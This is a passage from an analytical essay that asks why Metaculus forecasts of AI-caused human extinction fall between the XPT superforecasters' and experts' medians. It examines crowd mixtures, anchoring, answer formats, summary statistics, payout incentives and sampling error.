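where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

In an equal mix of the two groups, the median is the geometric midpoint, √(0.38 × 3), or about 1.1%. For the median to be 2%, the expert-like share of the crowd, *w*, would have to be about 79%, because about 42% of the expert-like answers and 80% of the others lie below 2%. Halving the assumed spread lowers this share only to 74%, and doubling it raises the share only to 80%.

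The same model gives an expert-like share of only 47% for January 2025, when the median on lbiii's question was 1.0%. If every forecast counted equally, the number of expert-like forecasters would have had to rise by about 39 by October, from about 21 to about 60, but only 32 people joined. The model can still fit these figures because Metaculus gives the newest eleven forecasts more than half the weight, and perhaps also because the site may have rounded the 2% up from something like 1.6%. But the median then depends largely on which group about a dozen recent forecasters belong to.

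### More worried crowds

The worried members of a crowd may differ from the XPT's experts. In a February 2026 survey before a private summit, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, and nobody answered below 5%. Their question covered all causes and a much broader outcome than AI extinction, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. Even so, people who give such answers would greatly change a crowd's median.

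An equal mix of superforecasters and people like these leaders would have a median between 6% and 7%, about six times the median for an equal mix of superforecasters and XPT experts. The median would be 2% if only 37% of the crowd were like these leaders and the rest were superforecasters, because all of the leaders' answers and a fifth of the superforecasters' are above 2%, which together make up about half the crowd. A Metaculus median of 2% could therefore come from a crowd made up mostly of XPT-style experts or from one that is nearly two-thirds superforecasters, so nobody can work out who is in the crowd from the median alone.

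Some audiences are more worried still. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns about superhuman AI, spoke there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The poll used a question adapted from ESPAI about AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Among the 89 people who completed surveys both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among ESPAI's researchers.

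Few people go to a talk with that title unless the subject already interests them. Kestin and Soares also changed the question by telling people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and by offering seven ranges instead of a blank for a number. The lowest range was "under 5%", which would have included the median forecasts of both the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. The middle option was "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people with no firm opinion. The tenfold difference from ESPAI therefore can't be attributed to the audience alone, but it is a reason to be cautious about estimates from self-selected crowds.

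### Does familiarity raise the estimates?

Metaculus users probably know the arguments about AI risk better than most people do, which could make them more like the XPT's experts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to look for a link between knowing such arguments and views about AI. The experts rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

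People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference was clearer when experts were asked whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those who knew about *scalable oversight* (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the others.

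(The often-repeated finding that only 21% of these experts had heard of instrumental convergence, which appears in Field's own abstract, is a misstatement. The 21% are those who knew at least a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, which leaves some who knew a little.)

Occupation mattered more than familiarity. Asked whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship program in which Field took part. Still, the gap suggests that a few safety researchers could noticeably change a small crowd's forecast.

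Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, so the study can't show how many percentage points separate the forecasts of people more and less familiar with AI safety. It also leaves open whether learning about AI safety makes people worried or worried people learn about it. Field leans toward the first explanation. But when participants read a randomly assigned passage, either a warning about technology or a news article that didn't mention extinction, their views barely changed and the two passages' effects didn't clearly differ. This is weak evidence about the effects of years of exposure, because participants read for only a few minutes.

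In the Harvard results, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same probabilities before the talk as people who had read little. After the talk, the estimates of people with little familiarity rose by 12 percentage points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. So familiarity may be associated with concern among AI researchers in general, but not among people who chose to attend a talk on extinction. Metaculus users who seek out a question on AI extinction may be more like that audience.

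### Estimates that people had already seen

An anchor is a number that influences someone's estimate simply because they have seen it. The XPT's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' median in the private first round was 6%.

Other published forecasts cluster around the same number. Hadshar lists 5% from Carlsmith, 5% from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, and 5.8% from the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The list also includes a much lower estimate, 0.0005%, from Fodor. The forecasts' deadlines and definitions vary. Many of these forecasters read each other's work, so the agreement around 5% may not be independent confirmation.

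Participants noticed the influence of earlier estimates. One, who put AI extinction at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and hadn't wanted to look even more extreme. Another recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's method of multiplying several probabilities, using their own numbers, and suspected that the method tends to give answers near 5%. If people who are unsure about each step give it a probability near one-half, a long chain will produce a small number whatever the subject. For example, six steps at 60% each give 4.7%.

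But the superforecasters saw the same material, and their first-round median was 0.5%. Either the anchor didn't affect their forecasts or it raised them. The organizers didn't give a random half of the participants a different list, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Metaculus users can see the crowd's current forecast as well as published ones. In January 2025, the page for lbiii's question marked the crowd's 1% on the scale where users enter their own forecasts. The page for Tamay's (2018) question about a fall in population from any cause had a similar layout, with the user's slider at 50% and the crowd's mark at 35%. A newcomer with no strong view might well enter a forecast close to the crowd's.

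Copying can't fully explain the platform figures, since the forecast on lbiii's question doubled in the nine months after visitors saw that 1%. Anchoring on the published 5% would also have to be strong. Someone who privately believed 0.38% would have to move almost two-thirds of the way to 5% on a logarithmic scale to reach 2%. That seems too far for most people who already have an opinion, but many users may not have one.

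### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of a question can affect answers far more than any of the anchors in the XPT's background material. The public survey that accompanied the XPT had 912 respondents, most of them from Britain or the United States, according to Williams. Answering in percentages, they gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause.

The researchers then showed the same people a list of ten events of known probability, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents now had to give their forecasts by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". Their median for AI extinction fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, which is nearly as large as the drop for extinction from any cause.

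The new answers aren't necessarily better. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. These respondents seem to have meant "as unlikely as anything you can show me" rather than a particular number. If asked for a percentage, people with the same attitude might say 1% or 2%.

People who are optimistic about AI can also give surprisingly high probabilities of extinction. Karger recalled an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic but that the chance wasn't zero, and suggested about 15%, which is five times the median of the XPT's AI experts.

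Examples of other rare events can sometimes improve an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez first said around one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed this to 1 in 70,000, close to the correct answer of about 1 in 50,000. This is only one person's guess, but it suggests that lists of rare events don't always push people toward tiny numbers. Karger's colleagues are now testing different formats on rare events whose frequencies they can look up.

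The public survey changed both the examples and the answer format, so it isn't yet clear which change mattered more. To separate them, researchers could give one group the same rare events written as percentages and another group the "1 in X" format with only common events.

No one has tried the "1 in X" format on superforecasters or domain experts. One employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because the experts had mostly formed their views beforehand and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But the public's answers fell by a factor of hundreds of thousands, so a smaller effect could still be very large. If the superforecasters' median fell a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, the results would be about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000. The experts would then be slightly less worried than the superforecasters,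 and there would be hardly any gap between the two groups for a platform's forecast to fall into.

The Metaculus crowd's forecast may fall between the other groups' because forecasters answer in percentages. People who consider extinction unlikely but possible tend to enter a small whole number, and both 1% and 2% lie between the other groups' figures of 0.38% and 3%. Superforecasters are more willing to go below 1%. The preference for whole numbers would also explain why the public and the Metaculus crowd both arrived at 2% for AI extinction despite having little else in common.

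### One set of answers, three summaries

Suppose ten people put the risk at 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their median is 1.5%, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. Their mean is 6.2%, and almost two-thirds of it comes from the person who said 40%.

Some forecasters prefer a third summary, the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 40% gives odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Multiplying the ten odds, taking the tenth root and converting the result back to a probability gives about 1.4%.

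The median and the geometric mean of this group's ten forecasts both fall between the figures for the XPT's superforecasters and its AI experts. The mean of the same ten forecasts is twice the experts' figure.

The geometric mean limits the influence of the person at 40% but is very sensitive to tiny answers. If one of the people at 0.1% changes their answer to one in a million, the geometric mean falls by half, to about 0.7%, while the median stays the same and the mean hardly changes. If anyone answers exactly 0%, the geometric mean is zero.

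These differences matter at least as much for the XPT's real answers, which varied far more than the ten in the example. Among superforecasters who gave a nonzero answer, the highest estimate of the chance of AI extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Across superforecasters and experts together, the middle 90% of nonzero answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%. Seven people answered exactly zero, so anyone calculating a geometric mean of odds would first have to drop those answers or replace them with an arbitrary small number.

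The lognormal model roughly illustrates how far a mean can be from a median. If answers above 100% count as 100%, the model's mean is about 2.5% for superforecasters and about 13% for experts. A careless comparison of the superforecasters' mean with the Metaculus median would therefore put Metaculus below both groups.

The choice of summary can't explain why Metaculus falls between the groups in the matched comparison, since all three figures are medians. But it may help explain why Manifold doesn't fall between them, because traders with extreme views and plenty of mana can pull a price much as the person at 40% pulls the mean. A price near 14% wouldn't be very surprising even if Manifold's traders had the same opinions as the XPT's experts.

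### Nobody collects after extinction

Someone who correctly predicts human extinction will never receive a score or a payout. Forecasters who care only about these rewards therefore do best to forecast as if extinction were impossible.

On Metaculus, the incentive comes from the logarithmic score. Suppose a user believes the risk is *r* and enters *p*. The expected score is

r × ln p + (1 − r) × ln(1 − p),

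which is highest when *p* equals *r*, so honesty pays. But if the user ignores futures in which everyone is dead, the first term disappears. The rest is highest when *p* is as low as the site allows, which is the strategy that a Metaculus user half-jokingly recommended in a comment quoted under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*.

The reward for following this advice is tiny. If humanity survives, a forecaster who enters 0.1% instead of 2% improves their score by 0.019, less than 3% of what they would gain by entering 0.1% instead of 50%. They would also have to wait until 2100 for it. Few people are likely to misstate their beliefs for that, though some may do it as a joke.

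Manifold traders have little incentive to bet on either outcome. Those who buy YES shares can't collect if humanity goes extinct. At a price of 14%, NO shares held until 2100 would gain about 0.2% a year before counting Manifold's loans, so skeptics have little reason to push the price down to their own estimate.

The payout problem should lower extinction forecasts on both sites. It could help explain why the Metaculus forecast is lower than that of the XPT's experts, but not why it is higher than that of the superforecasters, whose long-range forecasts earned them nothing whatever the outcome. If the problem has a large effect, the median of what Metaculus users actually believe is higher than 2% and may not fall between the two groups. Manifold's price is a reason to doubt that the effect is large, because it is the highest of these figures even though Manifold's traders have the most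 obvious reason not to bet on extinction.

### An eightfold gap is easy to hit

The experts' 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a platform's figure could fall between them by chance. If a group's median were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0.1% to 50% on a logarithmic scale, it would land between 0.38% and 3% about a third of the time, even if the group's members knew nothing about AI.

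Ranking the groups gives the same answer without assuming a range. If three groups are ranked at random, each has a one-in-three chance of being in the middle. Metaculus was in the middle for two of the four events that can be matched with the XPT. If the four results were independent, chance alone would produce at least two such cases about 41% of the time. The events overlap, so the results aren't independent, and two out of four is even less remarkable.

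The public survey's estimates of 2% for AI extinction and 5% for extinction from any cause both fell between the XPT groups' medians, as did its medians for AI extinction by 2030 and by 2050. Karger first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the superforecasters and experts that it couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet. The public has a better record of falling between the groups than Metaculus does, but nobody takes that as evidence that the public has weighed the arguments.

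Sampling error makes the ranking even less certain. Metaculus weights newer forecasts so heavily that, by the usual formula for weighted samples, the 76 forecasts in lbiii's question are about as informative as 29 equally weighted ones. The XPT also had 29 AI experts. If each group were a random sample from a larger population with the spread assumed earlier, the 95% margin for both medians would be a factor of about 2.5 in either direction, or 0.8% to 5% for Metaculus and 1.2% to 7.5% for the experts. The real answers were more scattered, so the real margins are probably wider. Chance alone could therefore account for the gap between Metaculus and the experts.

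### The case for a crowd that weighs arguments

It is still plausible that Metaculus users reached a middle figure by weighing the evidence from both groups. They can read the XPT's results and the reasons each group gave, they belong to neither group, and they have no professional reputation tied to the answer. An outsider who knew that the experts had predicted AI progress better, and that superforecasters had a better record on other subjects, might reasonably choose a figure between the two but closer to the experts' forecast. On a logarithmic scale, Metaculus's 2% is much closer to the experts' 3% than to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

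Combining many forecasts works well on questions whose answers can be checked, as the Forecasting Research Institute found with the XPT's short-range questions. If errors about AI extinction also partly cancel out, a varied crowd could be more accurate than a group whose members tend to make the same mistakes.

Newcomers may be more open to changing their minds than the XPT participants, who started with firm opinions. Karger and colleagues report that four months of argument in the XPT moved neither side much. At the Harvard event, 60% of the people with little prior familiarity gave a higher probability after an hour of talk and questions, and none gave a lower one. Kestin had deliberately raised counterarguments during the conversation, so the audience had heard at least some of the other side.

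The event is evidence that arguments can change newcomers' estimates, but not that newcomers reach a sound middle position. People weighing two sides might have moved in both directions, but the newcomers moved toward the speaker's view and may have felt some pressure to agree.

The distribution of users' forecasts is a better test. If most users had weighed both sides and compromised, their forecasts should cluster between those of the two groups. But the very high mean on lbiii's question in January 2025, and the 13% to 86% range on the Metaculus question about an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of humanity, don't fit that pattern. These crowds seem to hold several opposing views, with a median that happens to fall between them. Some users may well have weighed the arguments carefully, but the median could fall there even if none had.

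### The questions where the pattern fails

The two matched events with no specified cause help distinguish between these explanations. The crowd gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance on the question that jzima (2017) posted, the same as the superforecasters did. It gave a catastrophe from any cause a 35% chance, far higher than either XPT group did.

The mixture model can explain the first result but not the second. It implies that expert-like forecasters made up about 80% of the crowd on AI extinction, 85% on AI catastrophe, and none of it on extinction from any cause. The shares could conceivably differ this much if questions about AI attract more worried forecasters. But no mixture of groups with medians of 9% and 20% can have a median of 35%. That requires a third kind of forecaster, more pessimistic than either XPT group. The safety leaders show that such people exist, but not that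 many of them use Metaculus.

The payout problem fits both of these results fairly well, but it doesn't fit the forecasts about AI. Most forecasters would survive a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and could collect their scores, so the problem should make only the extinction forecast too low. For all causes together, the crowd's extinction forecast is about 3% of its catastrophe forecast, compared with 11% for superforecasters and 30% for experts. For AI, where the same distortion should appear, the crowd's ratio is 21%, between the superforecasters' 18% and the experts' 25%.

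Anchoring on the crowd's own figure would explain why forecasts on the same site can be so hard to reconcile. Each question displays its own crowd forecast, and newcomers to one page don't have to look at the others. Anchoring would keep an odd forecast in place but wouldn't explain how it arose. It also can't be very strong everywhere, since the forecast for an AI catastrophe killing at least 95% of humanity fell from 68% to 22% in less than a year.

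Whether the crowd's forecast falls between those of the two XPT groups also depends on how far apart the groups' medians are. The medians differed by a factor of about eight for AI extinction and nearly six for AI catastrophe, and the crowd's forecast fell between them on both questions. For extinction from any cause, they differed by a factor of six, and the crowd's forecast was at the edge of the gap. For catastrophe from any cause, they differed by a factor of only about 2.2, and the crowd's forecast fell outside the gap. This is roughly what one would expect if the crowd's forecasts had little to do with either group's, because a wider gap is more likely to contain an unrelated forecast.

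Metaculus users answered 35% when one group said 9% and the other 20%, and a crowd weighing the two groups' views would have no reason to go above both. The best defense of the compromise explanation is that Metaculus users answered three years later and may have learned something that neither group knew in 2022. But if new information can move them that far from both groups, the crowd isn't simply finding a compromise, and its 2% for AI extinction may not be one either.
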